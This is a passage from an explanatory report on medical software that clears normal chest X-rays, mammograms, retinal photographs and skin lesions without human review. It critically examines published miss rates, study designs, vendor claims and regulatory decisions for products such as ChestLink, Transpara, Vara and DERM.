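In the third stage, ChestLink issues final reports and the audit meetings continue. The manufacturer and the hospital decide together when to take this step. Oxipit evaluates the system's performance before letting it run alone, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, an article about the certification. At Vestre Viken, the manager in charge of the pilot said the trust would advance "once safety is well documented". Neither Oxipit's description of the stages nor the Norwegian announcement specifies a miss rate that the software must achieve first.

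Like NeoPath, Oxipit helps to judge the evidence and gains from a favourable verdict. The Swedish imaging company Sectra bought Oxipit in 2026, and part of the price depends on commercial and regulatory milestones (Sectra, 2026).

Oxipit expects the sort rate to range from a few per cent to 60%, depending on how healthy a hospital's patients are. Its scheme includes no fixed cap, so if a new X-ray machine made every film look healthier, the software would clear more films. The first-stage estimate offers some protection, because a hospital that expected a sort rate of 15% and sees 25% has reason to investigate.

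Without a cap, a hospital can also raise the sort rate by loosening the threshold. Leiden is using past films to model how many more it could clear if it accepted a slightly lower sensitivity. By contrast, NeoPath would have needed the FDA's approval to raise the AutoPap's limit.

### What the tests found

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested the software on 1,529 patients who had chest X-rays at four hospitals in the Copenhagen area in January 2020. The patients had a median age of 69 and included emergency cases, inpatients and outpatients. Two chest radiologists judged each X-ray without knowing the software's results, and a third settled disagreements.

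They called 429 films normal and 1,100 abnormal, including 617 with critical findings. ChestLink would have cleared 120 of the normal films and ten of the abnormal ones, a sort rate of 8.5% of all films. Vasilev and colleagues list the sort rate as 28%, but that is the share of normal films that ChestLink would have cleared.

The ten misses are 0.9% of the abnormal films but 7.7% of the films the software would have cleared. Only one showed a critical finding, and some of the others may have shown only minor changes, because the radiologists counted any abnormality. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported Plesner as saying that the team could not find a film on which the software "made a major mistake", which is hard to reconcile with the missed critical finding.

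The hospitals' original reports had mentioned an abnormality in only 72% of the abnormal films, and in 93.5% of those with critical findings, while ChestLink's sensitivity was 99.1% and 99.8% respectively. This does not show that the software reads films better than radiologists do, because it would have sent 91.5% of all films to a person. Sending the same number at random would have caught about 91.5% of the abnormal ones. Radiologists may also leave minor findings out of a report on purpose. The important figure for safety is how many of ChestLink's ten missed films the radiologists had reported correctly, which cannot be worked out from overall sensitivities.

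Aditya Kale, who led a much larger audit of 2018 films at University Hospital Birmingham, gave its results in an interview with Oxipit. Of nearly 200,000 films taken in a year, about 140,000 were of a type that ChestLink can process. The hospital had reported just over 63,000 of these as normal. ChestLink identified just under 15,000 of those as normal, which is 10.5% of the films it could process and about 7% of the year's total.

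The software and the original reports disagreed in 4% of cases, a figure that fell to 1% after a consultant radiologist reviewed them. Kale concluded that ChestLink misses only 1% of the cases that should count as abnormal. If he meant 1% of the roughly 77,000 abnormal films, the software would have cleared about 770 of them, or one in 20 of the films it cleared. If he meant 1% of the cleared films, it would have cleared about 150 abnormal ones.

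The review concentrated on cases where the software and the original report disagreed, so it would have missed disease that neither had detected, as in the AutoPap trial. The interview doesn't break down the software's missed diagnoses by severity, because Kale's team was still modelling what would have happened to those patients. Kale thought full deployment "might be a step too far" and wanted a period in shadow mode first.

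Oxipit's own figures are more favourable. The company claims a sensitivity of 99.9% at Leiden and at a public clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania. Its *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation* covers the Kaunas clinic, and its *ChestLink autonomous AI application clinical performance* summarises a study of primary care patients by researchers in Finland.

| Patients | Films | Sort rate | Sensitivity | Source of the figures |
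|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 8.5% | 99.1% | Plesner and colleagues |
| Birmingham hospital | about 140,000 | at least 10.5% | about 99%, on one reading of the interview | The hospital's audit lead, interviewed by Oxipit |
| Finnish primary care | 9,579 | about 18%, from the reported specificity | 99.8% | Oxipit, on a Finnish study |
| Leiden hospital | about 20,000 | 15–20% | 99.9% | Oxipit |
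| Kaunas clinic | not given | 26% | 99.9% | Oxipit |

Some of the difference in sort rates is expected, because primary care patients are healthier than people in hospital. Even among the Danish patients, the software's sort rate was higher for outpatients, at 11.6%, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023).

Miss rates among cleared cases differ widely despite the similar sensitivities. About half of Leiden's films are normal, so a sensitivity of 99.9% means about ten misses in 20,000 films, or roughly 3 per 1,000 cleared. The Danish rate was 77 per 1,000 cleared, including 8 per 1,000 with critical findings.

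The time savings are modest at these sort rates. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year and spends three to four minutes reading each. Clearing 15–20% of them would save 170 to 310 hours a year, less than a fifth of a full-time job. The actual saving is probably smaller because normal films are quicker to read.

### What is a normal chest film?

Someone reading a cervical smear is mainly looking for one disease process, with recognised grades from ASCUS to cancer. A chest film shows the lungs, heart, large blood vessels and bones, and can reveal pneumonia, a tumour, an enlarged heart or a broken rib. No single scale covers all these findings, and a film is normal only if it has none of them.

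This makes normal films hard to clear. Suppose software checks for 75 findings and raises a false alarm for each on 1% of healthy films. If the false alarms are independent, the share of healthy films with at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{75} \approx 53\%$$

To keep that share down to 10%, the software's false-alarm rate could be only about 0.14% per finding. In practice false alarms overlap, so the rate could be somewhat higher, but the need to keep it so low may explain why cautious software recognises so few normal films.

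It also makes safety harder to prove, because good results for one disease are weak evidence of good results for another. If 20 of the 617 critical films in the Danish study showed a particular disease and the software caught all 20, its true miss rate for that disease could still be as high as 14%.

Some findings are real but unimportant. Nash and colleagues point out that a normal film may look different in a young person than in an elderly patient with chronic lung disease. After an operation, the reader has to distinguish expected changes from those that need urgent treatment.

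The definition of an abnormal film can greatly change the results. The Danish radiologists called 72% of films abnormal. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, a Dutch study that also included inpatients, outpatients and emergency patients, the figure was about 13%, according to the counts that Vasilev and colleagues give. The patients may have differed, but the Dutch investigators looked for relevant abnormalities, while the Danish ones counted every abnormality.

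The software in the Dutch study missed 8% of the abnormal films, far more than ChestLink's 0.9%. But only 2% of the films it cleared were abnormal, compared with 7.7% in the Danish study.

*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), a study by Plesner's group of 1,961 patients with a different program, tried a more practical definition. Two radiologists used a pre-agreed list of findings that did not make a film "remarkable". Another radiologist graded the misses as critical, clinically significant or clinically insignificant. This is a better basis for deciding which films to leave unread, because it distinguishes a missed tumour from a missed scar. Nash and colleagues want the profession or regulators to agree on a definition, and manufacturers to disclose the one they used.

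### Who uses it without review?

Oxipit expected the first autonomous deployments in early 2023. Sectra (2026) described ChestLink as one of the most clinically validated examples of autonomous AI in radiology, but did not say how many hospitals use it without review. Sectra's product description, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, recommends it for sites that already run a "semi-autonomous workflow" and are ready to remove normal films from the radiologists' list.

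The clearest reports of live use come from occupational health. The Kaunas clinic introduced ChestLink for people who need a health certificate for work, and those who are healthy can go home without waiting for a report. Oxipit's *Embracing AI for efficient chest X-ray reporting and quality assurance* describes a clinic that uses autonomous reporting for the same kind of check. Such clinics are sensible places to start because most of the people they check are well. But both accounts come from the manufacturer, and neither establishes how much disease the software missed.

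Hospitals have been more hesitant. Leiden has not moved to the third stage because, it says, the law requires a physician to validate a result before anyone passes it on. Nash and colleagues say that UK rules on medical radiation require a person to sign off every report. Another program has marked "high confidence normal" films at one English hospital trust since December 2022 and at a second since March 2023, but Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023) describe it as decision support.

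The largest live study was done in Moscow and used different software. Of the 11 studies that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed, only two followed films as they arrived, and this was the only large one. The software classified 54.8% of 575,549 screening films as normal. Of those, 290 were abnormal, or 0.9 per 1,000. Costs fell by 43.7% over five months.

These figures should be treated with caution. The review reports no false alarms among some 315,000 normal films and puts the share of abnormal films at 45%, although it gives the usual range as 1–20%. One possible explanation is that the study counted every flagged film as abnormal. Vasilev also led the Moscow study, which the review rates at low risk of bias. The review calls the technology ready for clinical practice but grades the certainty of the evidence as low.

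The Moscow team also proposed having two independent programs read each film and clearing it only if both classify it as normal. They expected this to eliminate clinically significant errors and still cut costs by 40.4%. A second program would certainly catch some errors at low cost, but two programs trained on similar films may well miss the same unusual disease, so it cannot fully replace a person's check.

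### Objections and replies

Radiologists' most practical objection is that errors in films cleared by AI are hard to detect. Hospitals usually find reporting errors by comparing radiologists' readings, but nobody reads a cleared film. Nash and colleagues expect incident reports to reveal few of these errors, because staff seldom report problems with medical devices. They suggest rescreening a random sample of the cleared films.

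In Birmingham, a 10% sample would be about 1,500 films a year. It would contain four or five misses at the rate Leiden's figures imply (3 per 1,000), and more than 100 at the Danish rate. An audit of this size could therefore distinguish a good deployment from a bad one within a year, if the radiologists recognise what the software missed.

Such a sample would also help radiologists, who may tire sooner and lose their sense of what normal looks like if their remaining films are nearly all abnormal or difficult. Nash and colleagues propose mixing some normal films back into the list and giving radiologists more frequent breaks. Trainees could read collections of normal films or give a second report on cleared ones. In Denmark and Birmingham, however, ChestLink recognised only about a quarter of the normal films, so radiologists there would still have seen plenty.

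Responsibility for errors is harder to settle. Manufacturers' instructions usually make the health professional using the software responsible for every decision, which makes little sense when no professional has seen the X-ray. Some would hold the manufacturer liable and others the hospital, and Nash and colleagues expect the courts to help decide. Leiden is working on insurance, records of the software's decisions and rules for overriding them.

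Patients may object too. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI. They want hospitals to label reports written by software and let patients opt out. An opt-out respects patients' wishes, but it protects only those who know enough to use it.

Kale points out that an error rate that seems tolerable in one hospital affects many more people across a national health service. Patients in Glasgow may also have different diseases from those in Birmingham. Each hospital's analysis of its own past films partly addresses these problems, but a small hospital may have too few cases of a rare disease to learn much from it.

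Despite these objections, Nash and colleagues think British hospitals could soon use software such as ChestLink to report normal films, if the law changes and the safeguards are in place. They ask that it at least meet the professional standards for people who report chest X-rays.

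## What does breast screening show about clearing mammograms by machine?

In studies from Germany, Norway and Spain, software rated more than half of screening mammograms as normal, and these contained few of the cancers that radiologists found. But radiologists had read those mammograms too, so the studies do not show what happens when no radiologist reads them. A European certificate has allowed one company's software to report normal mammograms without a radiologist since September 2026, though no screening programme is known to use it that way.

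### From two readers to none

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, a practice called double reading. In Germany, they work independently, and if either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. The second reader catches some cancers the first missed, but about 97% of the mammograms are normal, according to Vara, a Berlin company that makes reading software.

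A programme with two readers per mammogram can hand over work to software gradually. The most cautious option is to use software as an extra check. In the British GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every mammogram without seeing the software's results. If they decided against recalling a woman whom the software had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram. This extra check can find more cancers, but it adds work.

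Software can also decide whether one or two people read a mammogram, replace one of the two readers throughout, or clear mammograms without anyone reading them. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, tested replacement on about 55,600 women. Software and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. Software alone found 2% fewer, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

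Results for one of these arrangements do not carry over to another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pooled three trials and estimated that software increased cancer detection by 13%, with a margin of error from 17% fewer cancers detected to 55% more. The review advises against using this figure because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

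### One reader instead of two

The Swedish trial MASAI tested Transpara, a program that chooses between single and double reading of mammograms. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara.

Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of mammograms received each score. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores. For scores of 8 and above, they could also display marks on suspicious areas after their own reading.

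| | With Transpara | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the MASAI trial, cancer detection rose by 29% and readings fell by 44%. This is strong evidence for the arrangement the trial tested, although all four sites were in south-west Sweden and used the same make of mammography machine.

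It is much weaker evidence for clearing mammograms by machine, because a radiologist still read every low-scoring one. As in the AutoPap trial, the gain could have come from the software's help with suspicious cases, even if dropping the second reader meant missing a few cancers among the low-scoring ones.

Radiologists were told to recall women with scores in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. This is a reason not to let the software recall women on its own.

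### What German radiologists found in "normal" mammograms

Germany's PRAIM study gives a direct count of the cancers that clearing mammograms by machine would have missed. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that Vara's software tagged 262,055 of 461,818 mammograms (57%) as normal, and that two radiologists still read all of those tagged normal.

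The radiologists found 45 cancers among the mammograms the software tagged normal, or 1.6% of the 2,881 cancers in the study. A random sample of the same size would have included about 1,630 cancers. Finding the 45 took about 524,000 readings, and the radiologists also recalled about 3,000 women in this group who turned out not to have cancer.

The figure of 45 may understate how many cancers radiologists would find without the software. When at least one of the two radiologists used it, they found 13 cancers per 100,000 mammograms tagged normal. When neither did, they found 23 per 100,000, which would amount to about 61 cancers in the whole group. The difference is barely statistically significant, and it could have arisen because radiologists chose when to use the software. But automation bias would have the same effect, and radiologists using the software typically spent 16 seconds on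 a mammogram tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds on one without a tag.

The researchers also simulated clearing by machine, assuming that nobody had read the mammograms the software tagged normal. The group with the software would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group and recalled 15% fewer women. *PRAIM*, an account of the study by the company Vara, calls this "a practical path forward".

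Many of the extra cancers were found through the software's "safety net", an alert that appears when a radiologist passes a mammogram that the software rates as highly suspicious. The alert led to 204 of the 1,679 cancers found with the software. Clearing mammograms by machine did not produce the extra cancers, and without the alerts it misses some. A programme could use the alerts and still have people read every mammogram.

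### The Spanish trial of clearing

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, came closer to testing whether software can clear mammograms. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the investigators compared two ways of reading the mammograms of 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram without software. In the other, the Transpara software classified low-risk mammograms as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, gives the dividing line as a score of 7.

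Unlike PRAIM's simulation, AITIC tested how well radiologists read the smaller set of mammograms left after the software had cleared the rest. But every mammogram also had a standard double reading, so no woman depended on the software alone.

Clearing mammograms by machine reduced readings by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, or about 30 more cancers, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about 220 more women recalled. The increases came from conventional mammograms. Just under half of the women had tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image from X-rays taken at several angles, and neither rate changed significantly for them.

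ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that screening with the software missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. That would be a gain of 43 cancers, but the detection rates imply a gain of about 30. If the 54 is right, screening with the software missed about 24 cancers that standard reading found. The software may have cleared the mammograms of 11 of these, and radiologists may have missed the other 13 or so among the remaining mammograms.

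ScreenPoint Medical also reports that 91% of the missed cancers, which would be ten of the 11, had been noticed by only one of the two standard readers. One of those readers, chosen at random and working alone, would have found about six of the 11. Removing one reader would thus miss about five cancers, and removing the other would miss about six more. MASAI tested only the removal of one reader for low-scoring mammograms.

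| Study | People who would read a low-risk mammogram under the tested arrangement | People who read it in the study |
|---|---|---|
| GEMINI | Two | Two |
| PRAIM | Two | Two |
| MASAI | One | One |
| Dembrower and colleagues, replacing one reader | One | Two |
| AITIC | None | Two |

### How many cancers would clearing miss?

Studies in which people read every mammogram can still show which cancers they would have had no chance to find if a machine had cleared some of the mammograms. A Norwegian simulation, *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, did this for 99,489 past examinations, which were also scored from 1 to 10.

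| Study | Share that would go unread | Screen-detected cancers among them | Cancers per 1,000 unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | 57% | 45 of 2,881 (1.6%) | 0.17 |
| Norway, scores 1–5 | 55% | 15 of 688 (2.2%) | 0.27 |
| Norway, scores 1–7 | 71% | 21 of 688 (3.1%) | 0.30 |
| AITIC | 64% | probably 11 of about 197 (5.6%) | about 0.6 |

These shares are more than twice the AutoPap's limit of a quarter, and the miss rates are still low, which is good evidence that the software ranks mammograms well. An earlier Swedish simulation included 547 women with cancer. According to the review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, the simulation's investigators concluded that software could clear many women without missing any cancer that radiologists would have found. In all the larger studies, however, the software missed some such cancers.

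The Norwegian figures also show how quickly the number of cancers among cleared mammograms can rise when the threshold is loosened. One scenario also cleared scores of 8 and 9 for women in the highest of four breast density categories, and another did the same for the second-highest category as well. Including that second category added 4,904 cleared mammograms and ten cancers, or 2 per 1,000, about seven times the rate for scores 1–7. Dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram, so a more lenient threshold for these women seems particularly hard to justify.

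### What interval cancers can reveal

The table leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, some of which appear later as interval cancers. An interval cancer is the outcome that matters most for a woman whose mammogram the machine has cleared.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report MASAI's final results on interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with Transpara and 1.76 with double reading, or about 82 cancers compared with 93. The rate with Transpara was 12% lower, but the true difference could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. That met the trial's standard, which allowed a rate up to 20% higher. The trial showed only that the rate with Transpara was not much higher, not that the software "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%"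 in the years after screening, as the news site ecancer reported.

Sensitivity was also higher with Transpara, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%. Most of that gain came from finding more cancers at screening, rather than from fewer being diagnosed afterwards. Some of the additional cancers may have grown too slowly to ever harm the women.

Even a trial as large as MASAI could not measure how many more cancers would be missed if a machine cleared mammograms. In PRAIM, clearing would have missed about 0.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives MASAI's margin of error as 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000. A trial would need nearly three million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.1 per 1,000.

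Many interval cancers would have appeared no matter who read the mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined 119 mammograms from Swiss women who later had interval cancers and saw no sign of cancer in 69% of them. The British study *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* classified only 13% of interval cancers as missed. Of 46 interval cancers in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, 17% were clear misses and another 22% had shown small but significant signs. The share classified as missed depends heavily on whether cancers that showed only faint signs are counted.

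Looking only at interval cancers among women whose mammograms the software rated normal would be more informative. Radiologists could re-read those mammograms mixed with healthy women's, without knowing which were which, to estimate how many of the cancers a person would have caught. Researchers could do this now, without leaving any mammogram unread, by running the software on the mammograms of MASAI's control group.

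They would need complete cancer records, which a screening service's own database may not provide. Kelly and colleagues found that local British databases could lack interval cancers, and added known cases until each service matched its nationally reported rate. PRAIM's researchers left interval cancers to a follow-up after two to three years, and no results from that follow-up appear to have been published.

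### Vara's certificate

Vara announced its European certification for "autonomous triage" on 2 September 2026, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). This was a step up from the certificate it had announced eleven months earlier, which covered using the software as an independent second reader, as Femtech Insider reported.

The new certificate covers only organised population screening, not women with symptoms or diagnostic work, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that at least one radiologist must read every mammogram the software does not clear. If the software cleared 57% of mammograms, as in PRAIM, and one radiologist read each of the others, 100 women would need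 43 human readings instead of 200. None of the studies described here tested that combination.

Vara's statement describes a safeguard called ATMON, a system that monitors each clinic's mammography equipment, daily performance, cancer detection and recall rate. If these signals go outside set limits, ATMON returns the clinic to full reading by radiologists. The statement does not give the limits, and it mentions neither a cap on the share of mammograms the software may clear nor a duty to re-read a sample of them.

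A single clinic's detection rate is unlikely to reveal missed cancers. A typical PRAIM site screened about 24,000 women a year and would find about 150 cancers. If the software began clearing one in ten of those cancers, the count would fall to about 135, but chance alone commonly moves it by about 12 from year to year.

Re-reading a sample would not help a single clinic much either. At PRAIM's miss rate, if the clinic re-read a tenth of its cleared mammograms, that sample would include a missed cancer about once every four years. Pooling samples from many clinics would work better. Vara says its software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany. If it cleared 57% of those and radiologists re-read a tenth of the cleared ones, the sample would include about two missed cancers a month. That would be enough to estimate the miss rate within a year or two if the radiologists recognised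 most of them.

Vara's chief technology officer, Stefan Bunk, co-wrote PRAIM, the main study Vara cites. The Next Web points out that PRAIM tested software-assisted double reading, not clearing. The certificate therefore rests partly on inferring that results from mammograms people read will hold for mammograms nobody reads. That inference is reasonable for the cancers radiologists would have found, because PRAIM counted them directly. It is much less secure for a clinic with new equipment or different patients.

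Vara names no programme that uses autonomous triage. It does not expect immediate adoption, which depends on national screening guidelines, but hopes the certificate will lead to more prospective research on autonomous reading. ScreenPoint Medical's certificate for Transpara does not cover autonomous use, despite the results from Córdoba.

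## How do eye and skin services let software clear patients?

In Scotland's diabetic eye screening, software clears about 40% of patients, and the programme photographs them again within a year or two. In English skin cancer clinics, a dermatologist at first checked every patient the software marked for discharge. The clinics may now drop that check once they are confident in how they use the software.

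### Sorting eye photographs in Scotland

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the leading cause of blindness among working-age people in rich countries and causes no symptoms until it is advanced. Since 2003, Scotland has invited people with diabetes to have their retinas photographed (Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston, 2015, *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme*).

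Since 2012, software called iGradingM has graded the photographs first. It checks whether they are good enough to grade and looks for microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels) and dot-shaped bleeds, which are early signs of retinopathy. If the photographs are good enough and it finds neither sign, it clears the patient. Human graders read the photographs of the other patients, about 60% of the total, according to *Scotland, United Kingdom*, a World Health Organization account of the programme.

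Clearing a patient of retinopathy is a much narrower task than clearing a chest X-ray. The software only has to detect the early signs of retinopathy, because eyes with dangerous retinopathy nearly always show them too.

A study of 6,722 Scottish patients suggested that the software could cut human grading by more than 45%. According to a summary by the American Academy of Ophthalmology, Scotland wanted to know whether it would work as well in other screening centres before using it nationally. In *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*, Fleming, Goatman and colleagues therefore ran it on photographs of 33,535 consecutive patients, which people had already graded.

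The software caught all 180 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous form. But it missed 31 of the 1,130 who needed referral for maculopathy, which affects the centre of the retina. It did not look for fatty deposits near the centre, which are one sign of maculopathy. The software would have cleared about 36% of patients, and roughly 2.5 in every 1,000 of those needed a referral for maculopathy.

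Experts made the final decision on cases where the software found no disease but the original graders had reported a problem. As in the AutoPap trial, disease that both the software and the graders missed was not counted.

*Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* (Goatman, Charnley and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of the software on 8,271 screening visits in South London. The software missed between four and ten of the 587 visits that needed a referral, depending on the version and the photographs used. One version also checked for fatty deposits and larger bleeds.

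### What happens after a patient is cleared

Apart from the software's narrow task, the main safeguard for a cleared patient is the next photograph. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly and produces more early signs over time, so the software has a better chance of catching a case it missed the first time. *Grading diabetic retinopathy (DR) using the Scottish grading protocol* gives a 12-month interval after a normal result. WHO describes recall every one or two years, and the longer interval gives a missed case more time to get worse.

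Checks on samples play a smaller part. Experts in the programme agree on quality-assurance grades for selected images, but Mellor, Mcgurnaghan and colleagues had such grades for only 744 images in *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* (2024). Even if the software had cleared all 744 without a single miss, that would not rule out a miss rate of 4 per 1,000.

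Mellor and colleagues trained a newer kind of software on Scottish photographs and compared it with iGradingM. The newer software would have cleared 56% of screening visits and missed 348 of the 22,948 visits at which patients needed a referral. That is about 0.7 missed referrals per 1,000 cleared visits, apparently much lower than the rate in the earlier audit.

However, the photographs date from 2006 to 2016, and Mellor and colleagues judged the new software against the programme's final grades. From 2012, a cleared patient's final grade presumably came from iGradingM, so patients whose disease both iGradingM and the new software missed would have counted as healthy. The new software's miss rate may therefore be higher than the study found. The study shows that Scotland could probably clear more patients, but it does not show that Scotland has switched to the new software.

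A better test would follow the patients iGradingM has cleared since 2012 and count how many needed a referral at their next visit. Scotland already takes the photographs this would need.

### A result without a specialist in the United States

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that screens for retinopathy without a specialist looking at the images. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or a repeat test in 12 months. The FDA set no cap on the share of patients the software may clear.

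In a trial of 900 patients, IDx-DR detected about 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and cleared about 90% of the others. If one patient in ten had retinopathy that advanced, the software would clear about 82% of patients, and 16 in every 1,000 patients it cleared would have the disease. That would be a poor trade-off in Scotland, where a trained grader would otherwise read the photographs. But the FDA noted that about half of Americans with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year, and for them the alternative was often no examination.

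### Photographing suspicious moles in England

British dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. These figures come from *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies.

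DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, sorts these patients after a family doctor has referred them. Clinic staff photograph each suspicious lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. The software assigns the lesion to one of seven categories, from melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, to benign. If a lesion could belong to more than one category, the software chooses the most serious. A patient whose lesions it all classifies as benign can leave the urgent pathway with advice to return if anything changes. An NHS dermatologist reviews the other patients.

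About a quarter of lesions are unsuitable for DERM, including those that are too large for the lens, hidden by hair, under a nail, or on the palms or soles. Skin Analytics sets DERM's thresholds to catch at least 95% of melanomas, and there is no cap on the share of patients DERM may discharge.

### What the second readers caught

At first, a dermatologist working for Skin Analytics reviewed every patient DERM recommended for discharge and could send the patient to the hospital's dermatologists instead. The company says in its *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) that it introduced this second read to reassure its NHS partners and intended to remove it over the coming year.

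*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports what the second readers found in Birmingham and West Suffolk. Some of its authors worked for Skin Analytics. The hospitals used one version of DERM from July 2021 and another from April to October 2022.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
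| Patients DERM would have discharged | 1,561 | 1,783 |
| Patients the second reader sent to the hospital instead | 583 | 734 |
| Of these, patients the hospital dermatologist then discharged | 206 | 270 |
| Cancers found among the patients sent on | 12 | 0 |

With the first version, second readers found a cancer in about one of every 130 patients they checked. Thomas and colleagues argue that the second version's record justifies removing the second read.

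In a published commentary, the dermatologist Pascale Guitera and her colleagues disagreed (Anderson, Lo and Guitera, 2024). They point out that DERM assessed only three-quarters of the 14,500 patients, and that the study did not break down the reasons for leaving out the rest. They also note that the share of patients with a recorded cancer fell by half in Birmingham and by almost 40% in West Suffolk when the second version arrived. They suspect that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy, so their cancers were not yet in the data.

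This is a serious objection, but it probably does not explain the whole result. At the first version's rate, the second readers should have found about 14 cancers among the 1,783 patients. Even if half of those were missing from the records, they should have found about seven, and finding none would rarely happen by chance. The second version was probably better, though it could still have missed a few cancers whose biopsies are not in the records.

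The follow-up was also too short. Thomas and colleagues report that no discharged patient had returned with a cancer, but the second version had been in use for only about six months. In a later, larger NHS dataset, patients who came back with the same lesion did so after 16 months on average.

### Forty missed melanomas

NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024) covers a larger set of 33,693 lesions that recent versions of DERM assessed between April 2022 and January 2024. DERM failed to flag 40 of the 835 melanomas for review, or about one in 21. Most of the 40 were probably still confined to the top layer of the skin, but at least one was a nodular melanoma, a fast-growing type.

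NHS England emphasises DERM's negative predictive value of 99.8%, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who examined patients in person. The dermatologists' figure comes from only two studies. DERM's figure counts every lesion that it did not label as melanoma, including many that it labelled as another kind of cancer and sent to a dermatologist. If DERM called 30–40% of the lesions benign, as its discharge rates suggest, the miss rate for melanoma among cleared lesions was 3–4 per 1,000 instead of 2.

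Direct comparisons are more useful, and they show that DERM and dermatologists catch fairly similar shares of skin cancers. In one study that NICE reviewed, DERM caught 94% and dermatologists working from photographs caught 97%. In another, DERM caught 96% and dermatologists who saw the patients caught 94%. Neither study was designed to show equivalence, and the difference in each could be due to chance.

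NICE cites an estimate that a second read would raise DERM's sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. In a clinic with 10,000 urgent referrals and 600 cancers, that would mean finding at most 18 more cancers. According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, the second read in such a clinic would cost about £60,000 and take about 900 appointments with hospital dermatologists. Finding each extra cancer would therefore cost at least £3,300 and take at least 50 appointments. Dropping the second read is defensible if the clinic uses those appointments to find more serious disease elsewhere, but NICE was unsure that DERM would free up dermatologists' time overall.

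### NICE's change of mind

In NICE's August draft of *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), the advisory committee wanted more research before the NHS used DERM. It warned in the consultation that the software might wrongly discharge one in 20 people with melanoma. After objections to the draft, a separate panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's rules for early assessments. The panel relied on the committee's own findings, including that DERM would probably not miss more cancers than a dermatologist and could halve the number of urgent cases dermatologists see.

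In May 2025, NICE recommended using DERM for three years while Skin Analytics gathers more evidence. Clinics must monitor its accuracy, and a health professional must review patients with black or brown skin. NICE also suggests human review for other patients where necessary.

NICE originally classed a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists reading photographs as "essential" evidence. In March 2026 it reclassified the comparison as supporting evidence, which is desirable but not required for a positive decision. Data on workload and on darker skin remain essential. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) rates the existing evidence on accuracy as good but indirect. The change is still hard to defend, because the comparison would show how many more cancers, if any, the NHS misses when nobody checks the discharges.

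### Dropping the second reader

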